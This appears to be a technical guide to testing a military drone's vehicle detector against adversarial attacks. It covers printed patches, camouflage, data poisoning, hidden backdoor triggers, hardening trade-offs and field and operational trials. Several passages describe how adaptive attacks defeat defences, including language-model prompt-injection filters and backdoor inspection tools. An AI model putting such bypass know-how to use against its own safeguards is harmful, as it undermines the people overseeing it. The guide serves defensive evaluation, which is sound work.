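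*Attacker effort* covers the queries, time, money and access that an attack requires. Some tests combine effort and damage in one number. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) gives a formula of this kind for a programme at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The red team's effectiveness is R = 1/(aP + bT + cC), where P is the share of the system's performance that survives the attack, T and C are the attack's time and cost on a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. A red team scores higher when it does more damage with less time and money.

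SABER applies the formula to whole systems, but recall can stand in for performance here. Damage gets a weight of 0.5, and time and cost get 0.25 each. The standard attack leaves P at 126/180 = 0.70, and if its time and cost are both 0.05, R is about 2.7. The adapted attack leaves P at 0.33, and with a time of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3, R is also about 2.7. An easy attack that does minor damage can therefore score nearly the same as a harder one that does serious damage, so someone deciding whether to field the drone needs to see damage and effort separately.

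The last row of the table follows a recommendation in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The team picks the most damaging attack for each image instead of reporting the attack with the best average. The standard attack hides ten trucks that the adapted attack does not, so together they hide 130. An enemy who can practise on a copy of the detector would also pick the most damaging attack for each image.

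Recording the detector's confidence in each truck also helps. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences for detecting cars from the air, uses the average confidence across all real objects as its main measure of whether a patch works. Suppose the drone's screen shows every detection with a confidence above 0.50. An attack that lowers a truck's confidence from 0.95 to 0.55 has a success rate of zero, but a slightly better version might hide the truck.

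### How a laboratory test produces false confidence

Many of the strongest attacks on images use the model's *gradient*, which shows, for every pixel, which direction of change would increase the model's error. Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without making the detector any more accurate on altered images. Changes just as small can still fool the detector, but the attack no longer finds them. The tester therefore sees a low success rate and wrongly concludes that the detector is resistant.

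The test results can expose this mistake. If an attacker who sees only the outputs does better than one who also has the parameters, the attack that uses the parameters is faulty. Success should also approach 100% as the team raises the permitted change, because eventually the attacker can paint over the truck completely. *LipSSD* (2026) plots a detector's score as the permitted change grows, because testing at a single limit does not show how quickly performance declines. An attack that does worse with more attempts may also be faulty. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, one method did slightly more damage with a single query than with ten, possibly because it relied on a procedure designed for image classifiers.

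Testers can also overestimate a defence when they use adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the developers had tested their work with adaptive attacks, a practice that was nearly unknown in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all 13 defences, including one designed to hide gradients, and reduced their accuracy well below what the developers had claimed.

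Developers often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that succeeded were consistently simpler than those the developers had tried, and no single strategy would have worked against every defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A programme should therefore budget for a specialist's time on each defence, even if it already has a good library of attacks.

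Five years later, defences for language models had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences against malicious instructions, including prompt injection. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the defences. One defence let through 2% of a fixed list of attacks but 96% of adaptive ones, and even the most resistant filter let through 71% of adaptive attacks. Against one system, the success rate rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

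Testing against a fixed list of attacks is misleading because developers design and train the model to resist those attacks. In ordinary machine learning, a model that has partly memorised its examples may still be useful, but an opponent can use an attack that isn't on the list.

The success rates of attacks on language models do not carry over to the drone detector, but that is no reason to think the detector is safer. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes automated attacks on language models as slow and less reliable than human experts. On images, though, simple programs have broken defences far more effectively than people working by hand. The drone team therefore needs someone who can rewrite attack software for a particular defence more than it needs a crowd of volunteers.

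### Looking for poisoned data and hidden triggers

Testers can detect some poisoning with an ordinary test set if they check recall for each vehicle type. Suppose an attacker removed the labels from one type of launcher in the training images, and the detector now finds 5% of those launchers and 90% of all other vehicles. If the launchers make up 4% of the vehicles in a correctly labelled test set, overall recall is 0.96 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.866, which looks only slightly disappointing, whereas the 5% recall for the launchers clearly shows the fault.

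A backdoor doesn't show up in such a table unless the test images contain its trigger. If an attacker taught the detector to ignore any truck with a certain symbol on its roof, adding another million test images without the symbol would not help testers distinguish the poisoned detector from a clean one.

The team can instead examine where the data came from. Bastian maps the places where an attacker could reach a military AI system, and poison can enter at several of them: the scene in front of the sensors during data collection, the sensors themselves, their link to the database, the database and the finished model. Provenance records, which state who collected, labeled and changed each image, help most with the database. A digital fingerprint of each file shows whether anyone has altered it since the record began, but not whether the original image was trustworthy. If an enemy parked specially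 painted trucks where the drone collects its training images, the records would show no tampering.

Auditors can also check a random sample of images against their marks. If an attacker altered 500 of 100,000 images, a sample of 600 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the attacker altered only 50, the chance falls to 26%, and the auditors would need a sample of about 5,800 to get back to 95%. Checking every image of the most important vehicles, such as launchers, is often a better use of their time. An auditor can still miss a trigger if the image carries the correct mark and the symbol looks like ordinary paint.

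The remaining option is to inspect the trained model. One approach searches for a small pattern that causes the same error on many images, since a clean model should not have such a shortcut. Another compares the model's internal activity across images of the same kind of vehicle and looks for a group of images that the model processes unusually. Both work best with the trained parameters, which is another reason to secure access to them in the contract.

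To interpret an inspection tool's results, testers need to know how often it misses a poisoned model and how often it flags a clean one. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in 100 is poisoned, and that the tool flags 90% of poisoned models and 10% of clean ones. A flagged model then has only about an 8% chance of being poisoned, which justifies further investigation but not rejecting the supplier. If the tool doesn't flag a model, the chance that it is poisoned falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

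That reassurance depends on the 90% detection rate, which developers measure on triggers that they or other researchers planted. An attacker who knows the tool can design a trigger to avoid it. If the tool caught only 10% of such triggers, it would flag poisoned and clean models equally often, so a clean result would leave the chance of poisoning at 1%. *The Attacker Moves Second* cites earlier studies in which researchers broke defences against backdoors and poisoning in this way, much as they broke defences against evasion. Before relying on an inspection tool, a programme can have its red team plant triggers in copies of its own detector and count how many the tool finds.

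### When hardening costs ordinary accuracy

Developers usually respond to a successful evasion attack by hardening the model. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, adversarial training has given meaningful resistance only when developers keep recalculating the attacks against the model as it learns. Even then, the model resists only the kinds of attack used in training. Hardening can also make the detector worse at its normal job, so a model hardened on the red team's advice may no longer meet its performance requirement.

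*VanillaBench* (2026) measured how much accuracy image classifiers lose on ordinary images when they are hardened. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the hardened models classified between 50% and 84% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 93.58% for an unhardened reference model. Under attack, they scored between 26% and 64%. Differences in network design explained some of the gap, but hardened models were still substantially less accurate than unhardened models of the same design.

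Detectors can lose less accuracy on unaltered images when they are hardened. *LipSSD* examines detectors designed to limit how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. On street scenes, one such detector scored 74.7 on unaltered images, compared with 78.7 for the ordinary version, and did much better under all six attacks tested. But hardening rarely closes the performance gap between unaltered and attacked images. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) discusses RobustDet, which outperformed two adversarially trained detectors on both kinds of image, but its mAP was still at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on unaltered ones.

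The training method also affects how much ordinary accuracy a model loses when it is hardened. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) hardened two models that recognise a location from a photograph. After three passes through the data, plain adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy by 9.5 and 6.9 points, compared with 2.2 and 1.4 points for a gentler method.

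The researchers then compared how well each method could resist attack while losing no more than five points of ordinary accuracy. The gentler method scored 47.3 and 55.3 under attack. Plain training produced no version within the limit. It eventually reached slightly higher scores, 56.1 and 58.3, but lost more than 13 points of ordinary accuracy. A programme can do the same by agreeing on the largest acceptable loss before hardening begins, so that nobody can adjust the limit afterwards to suit a favourite version.

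Suppose hardening the drone detector lowers its ordinary recall from 0.90 to 0.86 and raises its recall under the best new attacks from 0.25 to 0.50. If the enemy uses these attacks on a share q of the trucks, the hardened detector finds more trucks overall only when 0.25q is greater than 0.04(1 − q), or when q is above about 14%.

The share is hard to estimate, and it may change once the enemy learns what works. An average also counts all vehicles equally, while an enemy would save its patterns for the launchers. The commander may reasonably accept the loss of four ordinary trucks in 100 to find more launchers.

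Each hardened version therefore has to go through the ordinary and out-of-distribution test sets again, with results for each vehicle type. Hardening might keep the average within the limit and still ruin detection in fog, as it did for one of the models Ford and colleagues tested. The red team also has to attack the new version afresh, because an added defence can make a model easier to attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less resistant than adversarial training alone.

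### What the GARD programme left behind

Many of the US government's tools for this stage are connected with one DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). It set out to replace defences that work against one particular attack with defences against broad categories of attack, and to test them in realistic scenarios. DARPA's *GARD* lists four products that researchers from IBM, Google, MITRE, Two Six Technologies and the University of Chicago made available:

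- **Armory**, a virtual testbed for running repeatable evaluations of defences
- **the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)**, a library of attacks and defences
- **APRICOT**, a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in the real world
- **a self-study collection from Google**, with deliberately simple defences on which testers can practise

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) existed before DARPA's GARD programme, which paid to mature it, and Armory runs on it (DARPA, 2021). ART covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks. Inference means working out facts about the training data from the model.

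DARPA had passed some of the tools to the CDAO by March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). GARD was winding down by then. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists ART and Armory among the office's test tools. HEART, the library with the drone tutorial, is a selection from ART for military testers and belongs to the CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has also pointed testers to the GARD tools.

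Two DARPA officials have given different accounts of how far this work got. Matt Turek, deputy director of the office that ran GARD, said at the 2024 event covered by DefenseScoop that the programme had built state-of-the-art defences. A year later Bastian, who manages SABER in the same office, wrote that adequate tools for AI red teaming in operations did not exist, and that DoD's current practice was to find vulnerabilities in isolation. He was presenting a new programme to potential bidders, which gave him a reason to stress the gap. The two statements can both be true, because GARD's tools are mainly for attacking and defending models, while SABER deals with complete vehicles and drones.

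The tools make simple attacks easy to run and repeat, and HEART has an interface for people who write little code. But running every attack in such a library covers only a fixed list, and the compression example shows that the software may be unable to attack the complete defence. Smith advises assessors to document what they did not evaluate as well as what they did. For the drone detector, they might record that they calculated the standard attack without the compression step and did not run an adaptive attack within the same pixel budget.

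## Testing attacks through real sensors and in the field

In the laboratory, the red team changes image files directly, but an enemy crew can change only its truck and the ground around it. Light from the altered scene then passes through the air and a lens, and the resulting image goes through image processing, a radio link and tracking software before it reaches the operator's screen. Each of these steps can weaken an attack, so success in the laboratory does not prove that the attack would work in the field.

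An attack that fails in the laboratory may still work in the field. The enemy can make physical changes that a limit on pixel changes would exclude, such as hanging netting over a truck or putting a false load on its bed. Real equipment also adds noise, and *The Unseen Adversaries* found that patches succeeded more often on noisy images. The National Academies note that the way an AI component fits into the larger system can increase or reduce the opportunities for attack, so the red team has to test through the actual equipment.

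### From the truck to the detector

Distance weakens an adversarial pattern because each camera pixel covers a larger area and blends everything within it. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) calculated how much detail survives for decals on vehicle roofs in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. Their decal is 2 metres wide and made of 256 × 256 coloured squares. If each pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, the decal is about 36 pixels wide in the image, and each pixel blends about seven squares in each direction. At twice the altitude, the decal would be about 18 pixels wide with the same camera.

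Altitude limits the attack but doesn't necessarily defeat it, because a designer can use a coarser pattern, as Shrestha and colleagues did. A zoom lens also offsets the effect of altitude. Testers should therefore record how much ground each pixel covers as well as how high the drone flew. The 100-foot limit in RAND's trial is specific to the camera and patches used.

Viewing angle matters most for patterns that cover only part of the vehicle. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested camouflage in a simulator from all sides of a vehicle, at elevations of 0° to 60°. It identifies uncovered parts, such as tyres, as strong cues for the detector. The tyres are not visible to a drone directly overhead, so a pattern that fails from the side may still work from above.

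Outdoor light changes a pattern's apparent colours. According to *R-PGA* (2026), the simulations researchers use to design camouflage typically leave out or oversimplify lighting. Designers also usually aim for the best average result, which can produce camouflage that works well in most conditions but fails badly in a few.

Printers cannot reproduce every colour, but limiting an attack to printable colours doesn't always weaken it. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out what their printer could produce, then designed decals using only those colours. These decals worked better than decals designed from an even spread of colours against three of six segmentation models, and worse against two of four detectors.

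A camera's processor adjusts the image before the detector receives it. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) cites research showing that differences between cameras strongly affect how reliably a patch works. A red team that films with a commercial camera may get a different result than it would with the drone's own camera.

The effect of video compression depends on where the detector runs. A detector on board the drone can analyse images before they are compressed, so only the operator sees the degraded video. A detector at a ground station receives the degraded video too. Compression may remove fine detail from a pattern, but it can also cause errors by itself. The red team therefore needs footage of an unaltered truck, sent over the same link at the same data rate, for comparison.

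### Tracking over many frames

Tracking software links detections from successive frames, so an attack has to hide the truck long enough to defeat the tracker. The tracker's performance depends on how closely the detector's misses cluster, and this clustering was the weak point in RAND's calculation about video.

Suppose the detector analyses 30 frames per second during a one-minute pass, and a pattern hides the truck in 90% of frames. The tracker divides the video into groups of five frames and reports a truck when the detector finds it in at least three frames of a group. If detection in each frame is independent of the others, a group has only a 0.9% chance of producing a report. But over the 360 groups in the pass, the chance of at least one report is about 95%.

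Now suppose the result depends entirely on the direction of approach, so the pattern works for a whole pass or not at all. The pattern still hides the truck in 90% of frames across all passes, but the tracker reports the truck in only 10% of passes. Testers should therefore count passes rather than frames.

An opponent can also attack the tracker. Woo and Lee cite a 2024 study in which printable patches disrupted both object detection and the matching of objects from frame to frame. A red team that designs its pattern only to disrupt detection in single frames has not yet made an adaptive attack on a system with a tracker.

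### When a second sensor helps

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose the drone also carries a thermal camera, and that under attack the ordinary camera misses the truck in 60% of passes and the thermal camera in 20%.

If the system reports a truck when either sensor finds it, and the misses are independent, it misses the truck in 12% of passes. If the thermal camera fails only on passes where the ordinary camera also fails, the system misses it in 20%. But if the system requires both sensors to agree, perhaps to reduce false alarms, and the misses are independent, it misses the truck in 68% of passes, which is worse than using the ordinary camera alone. Some systems merge the data with a trained network instead of an explicit rule, so testers can measure the benefit only by attacking the combined system.

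Attackers can target both sensors at once. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) concerns coordinated deception of the camera and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) in self-driving cars. The survey *SoK* (2026) cites work on objects meant to be invisible to both camera and lidar, and on deceiving radar with passive reflectors. For the drone, the red team should attack each sensor separately to learn its weaknesses, then attack both on the same pass. Multiplying the separate miss rates to estimate how often both sensors miss assumes that the misses are independent, but an enemy will try to make them coincide.

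### What field experiments have found

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, attacked models that combine images from six cameras on a self-driving car into one overhead map. They designed camouflage for the whole body of an Audi, using a simulator and full access to one model. In 500 simulated test scenes, the camouflage cut that model's average precision from 0.618 to 0.191.

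They then printed the camouflage, stuck it to a full-size car and photographed the car with a six-camera rig. They collected 150 samples of the camouflaged car from various distances and directions, and 150 each of the car in normal paint and in an older camouflage called CNCA. Of the cars that each model had detected in normal paint, the new camouflage hid 49.6% from the model used in its design and between 42% and 64% from three others.

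Average precision and the share of hidden cars are different measures, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much effect the attack lost between the digital and physical tests. With at most 150 samples of a single car, chance could also move each physical figure by eight percentage points or more. Still, the result shows that adding cameras of the same kind doesn't reliably defeat camouflage that covers a vehicle from every side. It is weaker evidence about high-flying drones, because the main model's range is only about 51 metres.

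The decals that Shrestha and colleagues tested are closer to the drone's case, since the camera looks almost straight down. Their success rate in simulation was 0.121. The physical trial detected no transfer from simulation, but it could only show that the true rate was at most 0.133. Since that limit is above the simulated rate, the trial does not show that the decals work less well in the field.

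Twenty-one independent trials without a success would give the same limit at 95% confidence. Even if the true success rate were 0.121, all 21 trials would fail about 7% of the time.

Shrestha and colleagues also compared each decal with a control of the same size and found that much of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object on the roof. The design itself added no more than 0.026 to the success rate against any detector. Similarly, in Woo and Lee's digital tests, a designed roof patch lowered a detector's mAP from 56.2% to 6.0%, but a random pattern of the same size produced 72% of that drop, lowering mAP to 20.0%. Without such a control, a red team could credit its design with an effect that a plain tarpaulin would also have.

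Two earlier field trials had nearly opposite results. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed patches on three cars and filmed them from about 40 metres at one site and 60 metres at another. The patches substantially reduced the detector's confidence, but the effect varied with the car and the site. For the white car, roof patches cut confidence by 71–80% at the first site but only 25% at the second.

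*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in the California desert. The researchers filmed 22 videos of a Jeep, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres). They analysed the videos with four versions of one detector and called their patches "entirely ineffective".

| Experiment | Physical trial | Digital result | Physical result |
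|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Full-size car, six cameras, 150 samples | Average precision fell from 0.618 to 0.191 | 42–64% of previously detected cars missed |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Printed roof decals seen from above | Success rate 0.121 | No transfer detected; upper limit 0.133 |
| Du and colleagues, roof patches, 40 m site | Grey and white cars | Confidence cut by 71% on average | Cut by 66–80% |
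| Du and colleagues, roof patches, 60 m site | Grey, white and blue cars | Confidence cut by 88% on average | Cut by 25–79% |

Du and colleagues recorded 5,783 frames with patches and 1,568 without, but with only three cars, these amount to far fewer independent trials.

### Two ways to misread a test

The failure of one physical version of an attack is not enough reason to dismiss the attack. The desert trial differed from the earlier one in both altitude and patch design. Du and colleagues designed their patches using images of the sites where they would film, whereas Hartnett and colleagues used existing image collections that differed noticeably from the desert. Glare and dust also distorted the patches in the desert. Hartnett and colleagues conclude that, with current methods, such attacks pose no serious threat to overhead detectors, but they caution that they did not explore the possible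 settings systematically. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, limited to the patches and conditions they tested.

The opposite error is to report a laboratory success as an operational weakness. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100% success in a physical test that used projected images and 3D-printed models 180 mm long. The test used too few images for a reliable precision score. For one type of camouflage, the success criterion was also lenient compared with the hypothetical drone's settings. The detector's confidence stayed below 0.55, which counted as a miss, but the drone would still display a truck with a score of 0.54.

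A further test can usually separate the possible explanations:

| Result | What might explain it | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern works on image files but fails from the air | Poor printing, or too much distance | Photograph the print up close, then from increasing distances |
| It fails on every flight | No real effect, or too few flights | Redesign it using images from the site, then fly until the upper limit falls below the rate that matters |
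| It works in the field | The design, or simply covering the truck | Repeat with a random pattern of the same size |
| It hides the truck in single frames but the tracker still reports it | A strong tracker, or an attack that ignored it | Design an attack against the tracker and count whole passes |
| It fools the camera but not the combined system | Real protection from the second sensor, or an attack on only one sensor | Attack both sensors on the same pass |

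For the second row, the programme has to decide before flying what attack success rate it would accept. If it would accept 5%, the team needs 59 independent passes without a successful attack, by the same calculation as for mission failures.

### Combining simulation, rigs and range trials

Flight tests cannot cover every combination of pattern, altitude, direction and light. Testing one pattern on one truck at four altitudes, from 12 directions and in three kinds of light involves 144 conditions. A simulator can cover them all, and the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends using simulation to predict which live tests would add the most knowledge.

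The drone team can also use the simulator to help identify which vehicles are at risk. Lyu and colleagues state that camouflage is specific to one vehicle's shape and must be redesigned for a different class of vehicle. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by contrast, camouflage designed for an SUV also worked on a sports car and a minibus. The team should therefore try each pattern on several types of truck before deciding what to print.

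The next step is a hardware-in-the-loop rig, which connects the drone's real equipment to simulated scenes. (The DoD guidebook uses HITL for *human*-in-the-loop testing, so a test plan should spell the term out.) Filming a screen with the camera tests the lens and sensor, but the screen adds its own colours and pixels. Feeding images in behind the sensor avoids this problem but leaves the lens and sensor untested. In either case, the team first runs unaltered images through the rig and checks that the detector scores them as it scores the original files.

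The rig should run in real time when the test includes a tracker. The guidebook warns that faster simulations can lose realism if the software's decision-making works only in real time.

Scale models are a cheap intermediate step. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* used a 1:18 model car and achieved physical success rates of 66–73% against three groups of models. From 3 metres away, the model car appears the same size to a camera as a real car 54 metres away, but the test lacks 54 metres of haze and the vibration of a drone. The guidebook similarly warns that small stand-ins may not behave like the full system.

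Range trials then test a few conditions from the simulator's list. The team should choose some where the simulator predicts a strong effect, some where it predicts almost none, and some near the point where the prediction changes between the two. The team should also print at least one pattern that ranked low in simulation. In the digital tests by Du and colleagues, strips laid around a car worked better than a patch on its roof, but the patch worked better in the field, so a programme that printed only its best digital pattern would have tested the weaker physical attack. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depended on exact placement and background, while the roof patch moved with the car.

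### Checking that the simulator reproduces attacks

Testers usually validate a simulator by comparing its results with real ones when there is no attack, but a simulator that passes this check may still predict the effects of attacks incorrectly. In the following invented example, the drone team records the share of each type of truck detected in 100 simulated passes and 100 real passes under matching conditions.

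| Truck | Simulator | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Random pattern | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Designed pattern of the same size | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The results in the first row would pass a check of ordinary performance. The team isolates the effect of the design by subtracting the third row from the second, which gives 0.55 in the simulator and 0.18 on the range. Chance could move the range figure by about 0.12 in either direction, far too little to explain the difference, so this simulator greatly exaggerates the attack's effect.

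Running the same patterns through the rig helps locate the cause. If the rig's result is close to 0.55, the attack loses its effect outdoors, perhaps because of light, haze or the way the print sits on the truck. If the result is closer to 0.18, the cause is probably in the camera or the compression, and the developers can add the missing step to the simulation. They then need to check the revised simulation on patterns and conditions they did not use to correct it.

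A simulator can also make an attack look weaker than it is. In the simulation by Lyu and colleagues, CNCA lowered the main model's average precision only from 0.618 to 0.567, yet in the field it hid 30% of the cars that the model had previously detected. The two measures differ, and there was no random pattern for comparison, so part of the 30% may not be due to the design. Even so, a team that used the simulator to discard weak attacks might never have tried CNCA outdoors.

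The detector tested in the simulator must also be the one the programme will field. Lyu and colleagues found that their models performed much worse on simulated images than on real ones, so they trained the models further on 500 simulated samples before measuring the attack. That is reasonable in research, but a test programme that did the same would be testing a different version of the detector from the one it fields. If the fielded version cannot detect unaltered trucks in the simulator, the developers should improve the simulated images and leave the detector unchanged.

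The programme should decide before the range trials how much an attack's effect may differ between the simulator and the range. It should also accredit the simulator separately for each type of attack, because a simulator that reproduces printed patterns in daylight might not reproduce decoys, or the same patterns at dusk.

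## Running attacks inside the operational trial

A range trial can show that a printed pattern hides a truck from the drone's detector, but not whether the crew still completes its mission. The operator might find the truck by eye, or might spend so long checking the screen that time runs out. To measure the effect on the mission, the red team has to attack while a trained crew flies realistic missions. US operational testing already has a procedure for doing this with cyberattacks, and a programme can extend it to attacks on the model.

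### How testers run the two cyber stages

DoD's guidance divides cyber testing into six phases. Developmental testers lead the first four, and operational testers lead the last two, the *cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment* (cooperative assessment) and the *adversarial assessment*. In its *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), OPTEVFOR, the Navy's operational test agency, describes how it runs both.

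In the cooperative assessment, testers have full access to the system and work with its owners, operators and engineers. They explore and scan the system, exploit the weaknesses they find, and see what further access each one gives them. The results show how well the system prevents attacks. Testers then turn the weaknesses into "attacker storyboards" for the adversarial assessment. A storyboard portrays an insider, an outsider or a "nearsider", broadly someone who can get close to the system without authorised access.

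In the adversarial assessment, the red team carries out the storyboards in the system's intended environment, and testers watch how well the equipment and its operators limit the damage and recover. The Department of Defense's survivability manual requires trained operators for this work, including the system's cyber defenders. Testers evaluate whether they can detect, identify and respond to the threat, and recover during and after the mission.

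| | Cooperative assessment | Adversarial assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Red team or another qualified team, with the system's engineers and operators | Red team, and a trained unit with its maintainers and cyber defenders |
| Setting | Representative of operations, ideally with the same equipment as the adversarial assessment | The intended operational environment, with few exceptions |
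| Main data | Weaknesses, and the access, credentials and knowledge that each one requires | Mission effect, and how the system and crew limit it and recover |

The Navy starts planning at least nine months before the test, or more than twelve for a ship or a global network. Collecting documents takes most of the effort. For programmes on the oversight list, the handbook calls for a briefing to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation at least 180 days before the test and for the final plan 60 days before. The red team visits the site about 30 days before the test, and the Director's office receives the data within 30 days after the test. OPTEVFOR warns that suppliers sometimes hold technical information that the contract does not require them to deliver. For the drone programme, that could include the detector's parameters and training data.

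Programme offices and equipment owners can declare a component off-limits, so that the red team may not touch or scan it. They must justify this in writing, for example by citing a risk of injury or irrecoverable damage, but a shortage of spare parts is not a sufficient reason. The programme must then find another way to evaluate the component. If the drone's supplier persuaded the programme to put the model off-limits, the trial could still measure the crew's performance, but the report would have to record the missing attacks as a limitation.

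DoD's February 2025 guidebook for cyber operational testing was interim guidance, pending a joint guide for developmental and operational testers. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) took effect on 25 February 2026, but it prescribes procedures for developmental testing. Planners should therefore check which guidance now applies to the two operational stages.

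### Adding attacks on the model to each stage

Bastian proposed giving AI security its own cooperative and adversarial assessments, modelled on the cyber stages. A programme can do much of this now by adding specialists in AI models to the existing cyber stages.

During the cooperative assessment, the specialists take the attacks that worked in the laboratory and on the range and try them on the complete drone, with its radio link, tracker and operator's screen. For each attack, they record what the operator sees, how long the effect lasts, and what an enemy would need to carry it out. Meanwhile, their cyber colleagues try to reach the model file and the stored images.

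The two groups need to compare their findings, because OPTEVFOR defines a deficiency as a weakness or chain of weaknesses that lets an adversary affect the mission from a specific foothold. For example, a guessable password on a maintenance laptop might let an intruder copy the detector, and the enemy might then use the copy to design a better pattern. A cyber tester who reported only the password, or a specialist who reported only the pattern, would understate the danger.

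The attacks on the drone programme's ranked list could become these storyboards:

| Attack | Portrayed attacker | What the cooperative assessment establishes | What happens on the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy trucks | Outsider | Which decoys the detector reports, and from what distance | The enemy sets out decoys along the crew's route |
| Printed pattern | Outsider with a captured drone | Whether the pattern defeats the detector and tracker together | A patterned truck crosses the search area |
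| Altered model file | Nearsider with a maintenance laptop | Whether anyone can install the file, and whether the drone checks it | The crew takes off with the altered detector |
| Missing marks on launchers | Insider in the data supply | Whether auditors find the missing marks | The crew flies with a detector trained on poisoned data |

The last attack would require a specially trained detector. If the programme cannot produce one in time, control staff could remove all detections of that launcher from the operator's screen. Testers call this "white-carding", which means granting the attacker a step that the red team has not carried out. Testers would then learn how a crew copes with the fault, but not whether an insider could plant it. The storyboard should state which steps the red team carried out and which it assumed.

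After each mission with an altered model file, the maintainers also have to restore the original and confirm its digital fingerprint. Otherwise the next ordinary mission may use the altered detector. OPTEVFOR requires programmes to budget time and money for restoring a system after a test.

DoD's 2020 guidebook on cybersecurity testing encourages tighter integration with traditional system tests, and under the survivability manual, operational test agencies collect survivability data at operational tests they have already planned. The drone programme can follow this advice by mixing ordinary and attacked missions in random order during the same trial. The ordinary missions then provide a comparison for the attacked ones under the same weather and with the same crews, and the crews cannot tell from the schedule when to expect an attack.

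### How many missions the comparison needs

Suppose the programme wants to detect a fall in mission success from 0.90 to 0.70. It accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference when none exists (the significance level), and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the power). With equal numbers of ordinary and attacked missions, the usual approximation for the number n in each condition is:

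n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.90, p₂ is 0.70 and p̄ is their average, 0.80. z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ = 0.84 to 80% power. The first term in the square brackets is 1.96 × 0.566 = 1.109, and the second is 0.84 × 0.548 = 0.461. The square of their sum is about 2.46, and dividing by 0.20² gives 61.6. The programme therefore needs about 62 missions in each condition, or 124 altogether.

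The number depends strongly on the size of the fall. The table shows the formula's results for the invented estimates from the ranked list and for one weaker attack.

| Attack | Success under attack | Missions in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| Altered model file | 0.40 | 14 |
| Printed pattern | 0.70 | 62 |
| Decoy trucks | 0.75 | 100 |
| A weaker attack | 0.80 | 199 |

These are minimum figures. A more cautious version of the formula, which corrects for missions coming in whole numbers, raises 62 to 72 and 14 to 17. The formula also assumes that missions are independent, but missions by the same crew tend to resemble each other. If each crew flew ten missions, either all ordinary or all attacked, and the correlation between missions by the same crew were 0.05, the requirement would rise by 45%, from 62 to 90. The programme can avoid most of this increase by having every crew fly both kinds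 of mission.

Detecting a fall in the success rate is also different from showing that the drone misses its requirement of 0.80. If success under attack is really 0.70, the programme needs about 109 attacked missions for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 0.80, even with a one-sided test. A trial with 62 missions in each condition could therefore show that the pattern lowers the success rate while leaving some doubt about whether the attacked unit still meets the requirement. Planners need to decide which of the two the trial should test.

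### Ways to afford the missions

The programme has to fly ordinary missions for the operational trial anyway, so the cheapest design uses more ordinary missions than attacked ones. With three ordinary missions for each attacked one, 38 attacked and 114 ordinary missions have about the same power as 62 of each. The total rises from 124 to 152, but the red team, its trucks and its patterns are needed for only 38 flights instead of 62. The comparison is fair only if both kinds of mission are mixed over the same period. If the red team ran all its attacks in a foggy final week, testers could not separate the effect of the attacks from that of the fog.

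*Paired runs* reduce the number of missions needed by comparing similar missions with and without an attack. The testers match two missions by terrain, time of day, weather and number of vehicles, then choose at random which one to attack. The analysis depends on pairs in which one mission succeeds and the other fails, because pairs with the same outcome provide no information about the difference the attack makes.

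Suppose that only the ordinary mission succeeds in 22% of pairs, and only the attacked mission succeeds in 2%. The difference in success rates is still 0.20, but the programme needs only about 45 pairs, or 90 missions. If the matching has no effect on the results, it needs about 65 pairs, which is slightly worse than the unpaired design. A crew that flies both missions of a pair may remember where the trucks were, so testers should move them to equivalent positions before the second mission.

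Parking a patterned truck and a plain one in the same search area lets testers compare the two on every pass. This is a good way to measure the detector but a poor way to measure mission success, because an operator who sees the plain truck may look around it and find the patterned one.

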